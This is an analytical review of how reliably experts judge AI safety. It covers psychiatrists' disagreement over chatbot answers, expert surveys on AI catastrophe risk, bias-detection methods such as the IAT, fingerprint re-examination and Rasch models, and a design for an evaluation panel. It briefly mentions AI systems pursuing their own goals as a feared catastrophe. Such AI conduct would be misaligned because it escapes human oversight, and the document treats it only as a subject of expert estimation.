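In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained specialists agree about the safety of chatbot answers. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 invented messages from users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and addiction. Three certified psychiatrists, chosen for their different specialties and orientations, first attended a 90-minute calibration session, where they went through the rating scales, practised on other examples and discussed where their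 scores differed. Each then rated all 360 answers alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
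| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
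| All factors | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

Reliability for a single psychiatrist was poor on every factor. Across all factors, only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall ICC to 0.525, which is rated fair. By the same calculation, a developer would need nine psychiatrists like these to reach 0.75 overall, and 32 to reach 0.75 on the boundaries factor.

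The disagreement was often smaller than these figures suggest. The psychiatrists rated most of the answers as fairly safe, so there was little variation between answers for the ICC to detect. Jafari and colleagues also report the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the three scores from their mean, which ranged from 0.46 to 0.60 across the different kinds of risk. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 give 0.44, while scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67, so the highest and lowest scores were often about one point apart.

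The paper's abstract says the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In its table, disagreement was slightly higher for answers that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602) than for those about suicidal thoughts (0.598) or self-harm (0.566), and it was lowest for answers about ADHD (0.461). The abstract's emphasis on suicide still has some basis, since the six answers that divided the psychiatrists most all concerned suicide or self-harm. The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a seventh of a point.

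#### The dispute over boundaries

The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer states the chatbot's limits and says when to seek professional help. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, or 92%. Psychiatrist A gave a 4 to 170 answers, and C gave 163 of those a 2. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. A steady difference in strictness is a simpler explanation, since C's scores barely varied and the ICC was slightly above zero.

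In interviews after the rating, the psychiatrists described three outlooks:

- Psychiatrist A put safety first and began by asking "could this hurt someone?" An answer that avoided harm generally passed, even if it offered little therapeutic help. On boundaries, A was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help.
- Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help. B considered a safe answer a failure if it was so cold that the person would close the chat and not try again.
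- Psychiatrist C stressed culture and circumstances. A chatbot can't know how isolated its user is or whom they could turn to, so C wanted it to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. C was surprised by how few answers did so.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect conflicting but reasonable clinical philosophies, which neither averaging nor more training would reconcile. They suspect a longer calibration session would have produced conformity instead of better judgement. The interviews explain the scores on boundaries well, but two details in the appendix complicate the conclusion.

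The rubric's wording is one possible explanation. It gives a 2 to an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 to one that clearly states the chatbot's role and recommends professional care when warranted. An answer that recommends a doctor, doesn't overstep and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Expert A seems to have rewarded the referral, and Expert C to have penalised the missing disclaimer. A clearer rubric might have brought their scores much closer, but its writers would have had to settle the same question that divided A and C, whether a disclaimer is essential.

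C saw the least potential harm in the answers, averaging 4.73 on a severity scale where 5 means "No foreseeable harm", and B saw the most. Jafari and colleagues write instead that C saw the most harm as well as the least therapeutic value, and they take this as evidence of a coherent outlook. C could conceivably have read the scale backwards, but that would mean C thought a typical answer likely to cause death or irreversible injury. More probably, C was demanding about disclaimers and empathy but relaxed about danger, so a single measure of C's strictness would be misleading.

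The eight factors also overlapped. Scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so the psychiatrists hardly distinguished between them. B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C. B may have recorded one overall impression twice, while C treated the two as unrelated. Disagreement also varied by model, with GPT-5's answers causing the most about boundaries and Grok-4's the most about empathy. Reliability measured on one model may therefore not hold for another.

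Three psychiatrists are enough to prove that such disagreement is possible, but not that it is common. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask others to repeat the study with more panels. They chose psychiatrists who differed from one another, which may have increased the disagreement. Each psychiatrist also rated each answer only once, so the data can't show how much of the remaining variation was noise.

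The study can't isolate which part of a psychiatrist's background mattered. C was the only one with a cultural orientation, but also the only one with a PhD and the only one who specialised in both children and adults. A had four years of clinical experience and B had thirteen. The psychiatrists also had much in common, including training at American institutions and the use of cognitive behavioural therapy. Psychiatrists disagree outside chatbot evaluations too. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

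### Agreement on other tasks

OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time, which the company called fair reliability, but how far this exceeds chance depends on how often they called an answer desirable. If they did so for about half the answers, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they did so for 80% of the answers, chance alone would produce 68% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI's announcement includes neither the split nor a figure corrected for chance, so readers can't tell whether its clinicians agreed much better than the three psychiatrists. Using only two labels also hides differences of degree.

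Experts can agree almost completely when they check something concrete. For *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how AI models respond to physical dangers, two experts checked whether each response identified the source of the risk and the right next action. Where relevant, they also checked for a clarifying question or safety constraints. Before they discussed any differences, their agreement (kappa) was between 0.97 and 1.00 on every check.

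*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) describes a slightly harder task. Two professionals from the internet industry judged 198 actions by AI agents that operate mobile phones. They used a written safety protocol to label each action safe, unsafe or botched. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was probably between 0.69 and 0.85. Both raters worked in product operations, so they may have agreed partly because they had learned to look for the same things.

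#### Judging research proposals

Experts in the same field can still disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. All ten came from the MATS training fellowship or the Constellation research centre, and they had between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing it with one of the others. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two scorers who had not taken part in that discussion.

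Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement was 49% after discussion, so discussion didn't help overall, but it did seem to help researchers who said they were strongly confident. Their agreement with the others rose from 59% to 68%. These percentages come from only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after.

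TASTE, a benchmark of how well AI models judge such proposals, is best known for an estimated 77% agreement between human experts and its labels. Baig and colleagues based this estimate on 85 comparisons, selected because one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. This selection suits a benchmark, which needs clear answers, but a funder who asked two such researchers about an ordinary pair of proposals should expect agreement closer to chance.

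Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Better preparation could prevent many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work on future models, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. Professional background could plausibly affect the last two causes, but ten researchers are too few to test this. Baig and colleagues recommend matching proposals more closely to researchers' specialties, since some researchers had rated proposals outside their own.

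#### How often researchers report agreement

Comparisons like these are often impossible because papers omit agreement statistics. Caban examined 55 papers related to evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Another five gave only a raw percentage, so the total without such a measure is arguably 31. Some of these papers scored agents automatically or rated nothing. Caban also selected papers to cover different kinds of failure, so the proportions don't show how common the omission is across the field.

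Caban's check on the review itself fits the pattern in the other studies. When three language models independently classified the same papers, they and Caban agreed well on which statistic each paper reported (alpha = 0.834), which is printed in the paper, but poorly on whether its use was sound (alpha = 0.536), which requires judgement. Safety assessments include both kinds of question, so a single reliability figure for a whole assessment can hide poor agreement on the questions that require judgement.

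### Do field and outlook shift estimates of risk?

Experts have even less to go on when they forecast a catastrophe than when they rate a finished answer. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues found that the 272 experts' typical estimates of expected harm clustered around "substantial", a level that covers, for example, 1 to 99 deaths, but the experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals, than about risks with precedents, such as cybercrime. Some thought it implausible that AI systems with current designs would pursue their own goals, while others expected that a system that did could cause a catastrophe very quickly.

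The experts agreed more on who was vulnerable to AI risks. Saeri and colleagues counted experts as reaching consensus on an item if at least 90% of them rated it within one point of the median and most chose the median itself. By this test, experts reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The scale probably explains part of that difference, because nobody can rate above the top score, which leaves ratings near it less room to spread.

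#### Who answered the Delphi survey

The results depend on who chose to answer. Saeri and colleagues invited people they found through conferences, publications and referrals, and asked participants to suggest colleagues. Of the 826 people invited in these two ways, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other participants came through professional networks or nominated themselves. All participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. These requirements may have added to the effect of self-selection, because people who doubt that AI poses serious risks are less likely to meet them.

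The supplement shows that the panel was geographically narrower than its spread across 37 countries suggests. Of the 211 experts whose region is known, 79% were from Europe or North America, three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa. About 45% of the experts with a recorded employer worked at universities, and nine worked at companies developing the most advanced AI.

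However, the supplement doesn't break down the risk estimates by any of these groups, so readers can't tell whether women's estimates differed from men's, or academics' from those of government staff. Other researchers could look for such differences in the public data, though two African experts are too few to reveal much about African experts in general. Comparing disciplines would also be difficult because participants rated only the risks they knew about, so the people who estimated the danger of misaligned AI were partly different from those who estimated AI's effect on jobs.

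Everyone was asked which three of the 24 risks worried them most. Overreliance on AI came eighth on that list but only twentieth when specialists rated its severity, which doesn't fit the suspicion that specialists always exaggerate the risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's expertise may seem more vivid, or that experts had concerns the severity scale didn't capture. The two questions measured different things, so the gap doesn't show whether expertise raises or lowers concern.

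#### Specialists and generalist forecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a more direct comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and superforecasters estimate the chances of long-term disasters and try to persuade one another, and published the results in 2023. Saeri and colleagues cite research on the tournament which found that specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. They treat this as a reason for caution about their own panel, which consisted of specialists without a record of accurate forecasting.

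Saeri and colleagues quote tournament estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, far below the 21.5% their own Delphi panel gave for the most worrying risk. But the tournament counted only disasters that killed at least 800 million people, whereas the panel's threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A severe cyberattack could meet the panel's definition without coming near the tournament's. Much of the gap may therefore come from the definitions and not from the people who answered.

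That explanation doesn't work for the gap *within* the tournament, where both groups faced the same questions. Specialists may know of dangers that generalists miss, or they may have entered the field because they were already worried. Superforecasters have proved their skill mostly on events that can be checked within a few years, which is weak evidence that they can predict events that have never happened. In the institute's later biosecurity survey, both kinds of forecaster expected AI to become skilled at virology years later than it did, which gives some reason to doubt both groups. But forecasters who predict an ability too late haven't necessarily underestimated the harm it will cause.

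#### Familiarity with AI safety

AI experts also disagree about the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, informally called P(doom). Some prominent researchers put it near zero, while Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey designed to explain such differences. Field found that many respondents were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises another of Field's findings, that experts fall into two camps. Those who see AI as a controllable tool give a low probability of disaster, while those who see it as an uncontrollable agent give a high one.

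Field regards the lack of familiarity as a gap in "safety literacy" that influences how people assess the risk. On this view, some experts are unworried because they haven't encountered the main arguments. But the causation could also run the other way. People who already worry about AI may read more about its dangers, while those who find the first few arguments weak may stop reading. The term "literacy" suggests the first explanation because it implies that unfamiliarity is ignorance. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations. Surveying the same people before and after they studied the arguments would help, including some who had no wish to study them.

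Whatever causes experts to disagree, the choice of experts can change a risk estimate before anyone has examined a particular system. A panel of AI safety researchers will probably report a higher chance of catastrophe than a panel of machine learning engineers with little interest in safety. If a report averaged the two groups' estimates, a change in the proportion of each group could look like a change in the risk. Publishing the estimates by field and by familiarity with the safety literature would let readers distinguish these two kinds of change.

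## How can hidden bias in an expert's judgement be detected?

A safety panel can best detect hidden bias by checking whether an expert's judgements change when something irrelevant changes. Asking experts about their biases would be easiest, but people are bad at recognising their own. Psychologists have also tried to measure bias with reaction times.

### Why asking people does not suffice

People tend to notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) documented and named this tendency in *The Bias Blind Spot*. They first asked 24 Stanford students to rate how strongly they and the average American showed eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Stanford students might really be less biased than most Americans, so the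 psychologists asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller but still there, at 5.05 against 5.85. These students did not claim to be better than their classmates about procrastination or fear of public speaking, which people can easily notice in themselves, so vanity alone would not explain why they rated themselves as less biased.

Describing a bias to people who have just shown it doesn't help much either. In a further experiment, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student on traits such as objectivity and selfishness. They then read that 70 to 80% of people overrate themselves in this way. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) accepted that their own ratings were too flattering, while 63% called them accurate and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some of the 79 must have been right to rate themselves above average, since about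 half of any group is above its midpoint. But if the 91 were typical of Stanford students, at least 34 of the 79 had overrated themselves, compared with the 19 who said they had.

Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, attributes people's failure to see their own bias partly to introspection. People look for bias by examining their own thoughts, but bias mostly operates outside awareness, so they find nothing. They also assume that they see things as they are, and conclude that anyone who disagrees must be biased. An evaluator who favours a company will therefore remember weighing the evidence, and may sincerely report having no bias.

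Expertise doesn't seem to make people better at noticing their own bias. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* reports a survey of 403 experienced forensic examiners in 21 countries. Most believed that they were immune to bias or could reduce it by willpower, and many saw it in other examiners but not in themselves. In *Biases in ecological research*, scientists rated the risk of bias as much lower in their own studies than in other people's, and the gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among early-career ones. The survey measured only opinions, so senior scientists may in fact be more careful, but a panel's organisers shouldn't treat a long career as evidence of impartiality.

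Disclosure forms remain useful for collecting facts such as a former employer or a shareholding, which people can report accurately even though they can't reliably report whether those facts affect their judgement.

### The Implicit Association Test

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures reaction times, so it doesn't require self-knowledge. In a test about age, a person sorts faces and words as fast as possible with two keys. In one round, young faces and good words share one key, while elderly faces and bad words share the other. Another round reverses the pairing. The score depends on the difference between the rounds, and someone who is faster and more accurate in the first is presumed to associate good things more strongly with youth than with old age.

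A test used to screen people should give the same person a similar score each time. Psychologists check this *test-retest reliability* by correlating the scores from two sittings, where 1 means everyone keeps the same relative position and 0 means the first score doesn't help predict the second. Longitudinal studies have found low correlations for implicit measures over days, weeks and months. Suppose the correlation were 0.5 and an organiser excluded the tenth of candidates with the most biased scores. If all the candidates retook the test, only about a third of those excluded would be in that tenth again.

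A change in a person's bias score doesn't necessarily mean that their bias has changed. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) found that some of the mental processes behind racial bias scores are more stable over time than others. Some of the change in a score may therefore come from the situation or from imprecise measurement.

#### Does the test predict behaviour?

Researchers have argued for years about whether IAT scores predict how people treat others. The table shows the average correlations from the main meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The last column converts each correlation into the percentage of randomly chosen pairs of people in which the one with the more biased score would also behave in the more biased way. Chance alone would give 50%. These percentages assume that scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve.

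| Meta-analysis | Studies covered | Average correlation | Right about which of two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald and colleagues | All topics, including consumer choices | 0.274 | 59% |
| Greenwald and colleagues | Attitudes to black and white people | 0.236 | 58% |
| Oswald and colleagues | Race and ethnicity | 0.148 | 55% |
| Kurdi and colleagues | All kinds of social groups | about 0.10 | 53% |
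| Kurdi and colleagues | 13 results from studies with the most favourable methods | 0.37 | 62% |

The most favourable overall average for how well the Implicit Association Test (IAT) predicts behaviour comes from *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), by Greenwald, one of the test's creators, Poehlman and colleagues. They found that asking people directly about their attitudes predicted behaviour better than the IAT on average (0.361), but less well on sensitive topics, where people may hide what they think. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2013), by Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, concluded that the IAT gave little insight into who would discriminate against whom, and no more than direct questions did. Greenwald (2015) replied that the results differed mostly because his team had included only correlations that theory predicted, while Oswald's had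 added many that no theory predicted. That is a reasonable defence of the theory behind the test, but it helps less with screening, because an organiser often won't know in advance which behaviours the test ought to predict.

Two of the test's leading defenders, Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji, also helped write the largest of these analyses. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, pooled 217 research reports with 36,071 participants. The correlations between IAT scores and behaviour varied so much that they expected 90% of true effects to fall between −0.14 and 0.32. The typical study had only 40 participants, and they wrote that many of the studies should never have been undertaken. They also estimated that the IAT helps predict behaviour beyond what direct questions reveal, with a coefficient of 0.14. The critical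 blog Replication Index objects that this figure corrects for measurement error, so it describes a perfectly reliable test rather than the actual IAT.

An organiser could try to build a better test, for example one that measures associations between particular AI companies and danger. The 0.37 in the table gives some support to this idea, but it comes from a small set of results selected for their methods, and even a test that good would be wrong about 38% of such pairs. Predicting one person's behaviour is harder still. *Strong Claims and Weak Evidence* reanalysed two influential studies and found that IAT scores reduced prediction errors by only tiny amounts.

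The Implicit Association Test should not be used to screen evaluators. Project Implicit, which runs the test's public website, says in its *Ethical Considerations* that the test "cannot and should not be used for diagnostic or selection purposes". It regards choosing jurors by their scores as unjustifiable, but approves of using the test to teach jurors about implicit bias. It also warns that people can deliberately influence their results, and someone who wanted a place on a panel would have a reason to do so.

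### Changing one irrelevant detail

A more direct approach is to give evaluators the same material in two versions that differ only in a feature that shouldn't matter. If an organiser assigns the versions at random and one gets consistently better scores, the feature must have caused the difference.

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review*, used this method on applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Black scientists win its grants less often than white scientists, but that could result from biased reviewers or from earlier disadvantages, such as worse mentoring. The researchers obtained 48 real proposals, half of which had won funding, and changed each applicant's name throughout, even in the bibliography and letters of support, but left the science unchanged. They used names such as Brett, Kristin, Jamal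 and Tanisha to suggest that the applicant was a white man, white woman, black man or black woman, respectively.

The analysis covered 412 scientists, who each reviewed three proposals in their own field for $300. Judging by the names, two of the three seemed to come from white men. Only one seemed to come from someone else, because a reviewer who saw several such proposals might have guessed the study's purpose. The reviewers knew that the researchers had modified the proposals, but not how.

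On the NIH's scale from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), proposals under white women's names scored 0.11 points better than the same proposals under white men's names. Those under black women's names scored 0.15 points better, and those under black men's names scored 0.13 points worse. Chance could easily explain all three differences.

Forscher and colleagues also ran an *equivalence test*, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists. They chose half a point, a quarter of the gap between their funded and unfunded proposals, as the threshold for a difference that would matter in practice. The data ruled out a bias that large for all three groups. When they repeated the analysis in 4,536 ways, 97.1% of the estimates stayed significantly below half a point. They acknowledge that the threshold was partly a matter of judgement, and a smaller bias could still determine whether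 a proposal close to the funding line is funded.

The experiment covered only the first round of review, before the panel discusses proposals. Its reviewers had a lighter workload than real reviewers and knew they were in a study, either of which could have made them more careful. The researchers left each applicant's institution unchanged, so they didn't test whether reviewers favour famous universities.

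A more important limit for anyone checking a particular panel is that the experiment measured an average across reviewers. If one reviewer marked down black applicants and another favoured them, their biases would have cancelled out. Each reviewer gave three scores, only one of them for a proposal with a name that didn't suggest a white man, and that is far too little data to detect bias in an individual.

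### Repeating an expert's own past cases

Comparing experts' judgements with their own earlier ones removes differences between people. The psychologist Itiel Dror did this with fingerprint examiners, who decide whether a print from a crime scene matches a suspect's. The FBI had wrongly matched a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to an innocent man, and several other experts had confirmed the match. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron used that notorious mistake to create a misleading context.

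Five fingerprint examiners, with an average of 17 years' experience, agreed to be tested at an unannounced time in the next year. A colleague later showed each of them a pair of prints that the examiner had judged a definite match about five years earlier, but said it was the FBI's mistaken match. The colleague told them to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One examiner again found a match, three now found a definite non-match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

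Dror and colleagues had no comparison group that saw old cases without the misleading story, so some of the changes could have been noise. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) provides a rough baseline. In that study, 72 examiners each judged 25 pairs of prints that they had also judged about seven months before, without being told that they were repeats. The examiners repeated about 90% of their decisions, and most of the changes were to "inconclusive". If each of Dror's five examiners had a 10% chance of changing their decision, four or more would do so in about one in 2,000 experiments. Dror's choice of prints or the longer interval between judgements may have made changes more likely than 10%, but probably not likely enough to explain the result.

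Dror and Charlton then ran a larger test with a control. Six examiners each re-examined eight of their own old cases, four without background information and four with routine information that contradicted their earlier decision, such as a confession where the examiner had found no match. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) summarises the result as examiners changing 17% of their judgements after receiving such information. That is 4 out of 24, but the examiners also changed 2 of the 24 judgements they made without it, so the information may account for only two of the four changes.

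The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Examiners made four changes when given a misleading story, all to earlier matches and all in the direction the story suggested. They changed 4 of 12 earlier matches with a story, compared with 1 of 12 without one. No examiner was persuaded by a story to turn a non-match into a match. These numbers are tiny, and one examiner made three of the six changes. Later evidence is mixed. Researchers have found similar effects in several other forensic fields, but Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, found that hiding case information from examiners made no difference.

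Difficulty may explain some of this variation. In an earlier experiment by Dror's group, 27 students compared prints after reading about crimes. Violent stories and photographs had no effect on their judgements of clear prints. When the prints were ambiguous, the students found a match 47% of the time with no story and 66% after the most disturbing material, which also included words such as "guilty" flashed on the screen. The students saw the conditions in a fixed order, so fatigue or practice could have contributed. Still, an organiser who plants only easy cases will probably miss a bias that affects hard ones.

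### Measuring strictness with the many-facet Rasch model

Altered and repeated items are good for finding bias caused by a known feature. Another approach is to look for patterns in the ordinary scores. If all evaluators rate the same answers, a statistician can estimate how strict each evaluator is and whether that strictness depends on the topic. The many-facet Rasch model estimates both, and Niu and colleagues have applied it to AI safety raters.

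For a scale with several scores, the model is:

ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *S* − *D* − *C* − *F*ₖ

*P*ₖ is the probability that an evaluator gives an answer the score *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score just below. *S* is how safe the answer is, *D* is how hard the criterion is to satisfy, *C* is the evaluator's severity, and *F*ₖ is how hard it is to get from score *k* − 1 to *k*. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds, so *S*, *D*, *C* and *F*ₖ are all measured on a log-odds scale. The odds of the higher score rise with the answer's safety and fall with the evaluator's severity.

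Severity can also vary by topic. An evaluator may be lenient about medical advice but strict about self-harm, a pattern known as a *rater-by-topic interaction*. The model subtracts another term, *I*, for the extra severity an evaluator shows on one topic.

*F*ₖ can be dropped when the only scores are pass and fail. In the invented example below, both answers are borderline (*S* = 0) and the criterion is of average difficulty (*D* = 0), so the logarithm of the odds of a pass is −*C* − *I*.

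| Evaluator | Topic | General severity *C* | Extra severity *I* | Log-odds of a pass | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Medical advice | −1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Strict | Medical advice | 1 | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| Lenient | Self-harm | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Strict | Self-harm | 1 | 0 | −1 | 27% |

The same medical answer will probably pass with the lenient evaluator and fail with the strict one. Adding evaluators similar to either one makes the verdict depend more on who is judging. With a majority vote, three evaluators like the lenient one would pass the answer 82% of the time, compared with 18% for three like the strict one. The normally lenient evaluator will probably fail a borderline answer on self-harm, but a single figure for that person's severity would not show this.

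If one evaluator rated only cybersecurity answers and another only medical ones, low scores from the first could mean either a strict evaluator or unsafe answers. To tell which, both evaluators need to rate some of the same answers, or other evaluators need to rate some from each set.

#### What the model cannot detect

The model detects differences between evaluators but cannot determine which of them is right. The strict evaluator in the example may be too harsh, or may be the only one who noticed a dangerous drug interaction. The model also could not settle whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI, the question on which the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed. Raising Psychiatrist C's low scores for boundaries would treat a considered opinion as a measurement error.

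A bias that all the evaluators share cannot be detected from their scores. The scores depend on the answer's safety minus the evaluator's severity (*S* − *C*), so adding the same amount to every *S* and every *C* changes nothing observable. To settle on one set of values, statisticians set the average severity to zero. Suppose an answer about heart attacks is unsafe (*S* = −1), but all the evaluators are too lenient about it (*C* = −2). The difference is 1, so each has a 73% chance of passing it. With average severity set to zero, the model counts the evaluators' shared leniency as safety in the answer and estimates that the answer is fairly safe (*S* = 1).

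Only information from outside the panel can expose a mistake that its members share. Ulery and colleagues used fingerprints whose true source they knew, so they could tell whether examiners erred more towards false matches or missed ones. In the original test, examiners wrongly declared a match for 0.1% of the non-matching pairs they judged good enough to identify someone. They wrongly ruled out 7.5% of true matches, and 85% of examiners made that mistake at least once. No two examiners made the same false match, but they often missed the same true ones. A second examiner would therefore have been more likely to catch a false match than a missed one.

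### A design for an AI safety panel

A single assessment can combine these methods. For example, a panel of 12 evaluators could mark chatbot answers as pass or fail on four topics. Each evaluator would make 120 judgements, in two rounds several weeks apart.

| Items for each evaluator | How they appear | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| 80 different answers, 20 per topic, the same for everyone | First round, without the developer's name | Severity, overall and by topic |
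| 20 repeats | Second round, still without a name | Noise |
| 20 altered repeats | Second round, with one of two developers' names, assigned at random | Whether the name changes the verdict |

Deleting the developer's name from the page may not hide the developer's identity, because a model may mention its maker or have a recognisable style. The organisers should therefore ask evaluators at the end to guess who developed each model. If they guess much better than chance, the developers' identities were not hidden. Some evaluators will also suspect the purpose of the study when names appear on a few items. Forscher and colleagues faced a similar problem and excluded 34 reviewers who had probably discovered that the applicants were fictitious.

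The altered repeats use randomised labels, as the NIH experiment did, and let the organisers compare evaluators' verdicts with their earlier ones, as the fingerprint studies did. The organisers should choose mostly borderline answers for both sets of repeats. The plain repeats show how often evaluators change their minds for no apparent reason, a comparison that Dror's first study lacked. If evaluators change about 10% of their verdicts, as fingerprint examiners do, a typical evaluator will change 2 of the 20. An evaluator with that rate would change 6 or more only about 1% of the time, so such a result would deserve a closer look.

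Together, the evaluators would judge 120 altered repeats under each developer's name. Assuming the same 10% rate of random changes, this would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 12 percentage points in pass rates. A single evaluator would judge only ten items under each name, so the gap would have to be about 40 points to be detected as reliably. The design can therefore show that a company's name sways the panel, but it will rarely identify which evaluators are swayed.

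An individual's severity by topic is easier to measure, though the estimates are still imprecise. Twenty pass-or-fail judgements give a standard error of at least 0.45 on the model's scale. That is precise enough to detect the lenient evaluator's extra 1.5 on self-harm, but not a difference of 0.5. With twelve evaluators and four topics, there are 48 estimates, and two or three will look unusual by chance. An unusual score is a reason to ask the evaluator to explain some verdicts, as Jafari and colleagues did with their psychiatrists, before anyone corrects it.

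To look for a shared bias, the organisers should include among the 80 answers perhaps a dozen for which outside evidence has already settled the correct verdict, such as medical advice that clinical trials have shown to be dangerous. Such answers are hard to find for harms that have never happened, and they cannot exist where the disagreement is about values.

The design works better for rating individual answers than for reviewing a developer's safety case. A reviewer can't assess a company's precautions without learning a lot about the company, and its past conduct may be relevant evidence. In a short assessment, evaluators who see an answer again after two days will probably remember it, so the organisers could drop the repeats and randomise the names between evaluators, as in the NIH experiment. Either way, evaluators should agree in advance to hidden tests without knowing when they will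 come, as Dror's fingerprint examiners did.

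## When should a diverse panel judge better than a uniform one?

An organiser who can't detect a bias that a whole panel shares can still try to choose members who are unlikely to share one. Mathematicians and social scientists have worked out when that should make a panel more accurate. Their results depend on how the members' errors differ, so knowing that the members differ in nationality or profession isn't enough.

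### The diversity prediction theorem

Suppose several evaluators estimate the same quantity, such as the chance that someone will misuse a model within a year, and the panel reports the mean. Its error depends on how wrong the members are individually and on how far apart their estimates lie. The social scientist Scott Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, calls this relationship the *diversity prediction theorem*:

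Squared error of the panel's mean = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

The proof is short. Let *T* be the true value, *x* one member's estimate and *M* the mean of all the estimates. The member's error, *x* − *T*, equals (*x* − *M*) + (*M* − *T*). Squaring it gives:

(*x* − *T*)² = (*x* − *M*)² + 2(*x* − *M*)(*M* − *T*) + (*M* − *T*)²

When we average each term over all the members, the middle term disappears because the estimates' deviations from their mean cancel out. The average squared individual error therefore equals the variance plus the panel's squared error, and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the theorem.

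The table applies it to four invented panels that estimate a risk whose true value is 20%.

| Estimates (%) | Mean | Average squared individual error | Variance of the estimates | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | 10 | 102.7 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 5, 15, 34 | 18 | 148.7 | 144.7 | 4 |
| 0, 10, 20 | 10 | 166.7 | 66.7 | 100 |
| 20, 20, 50 | 30 | 300 | 200 | 100 |

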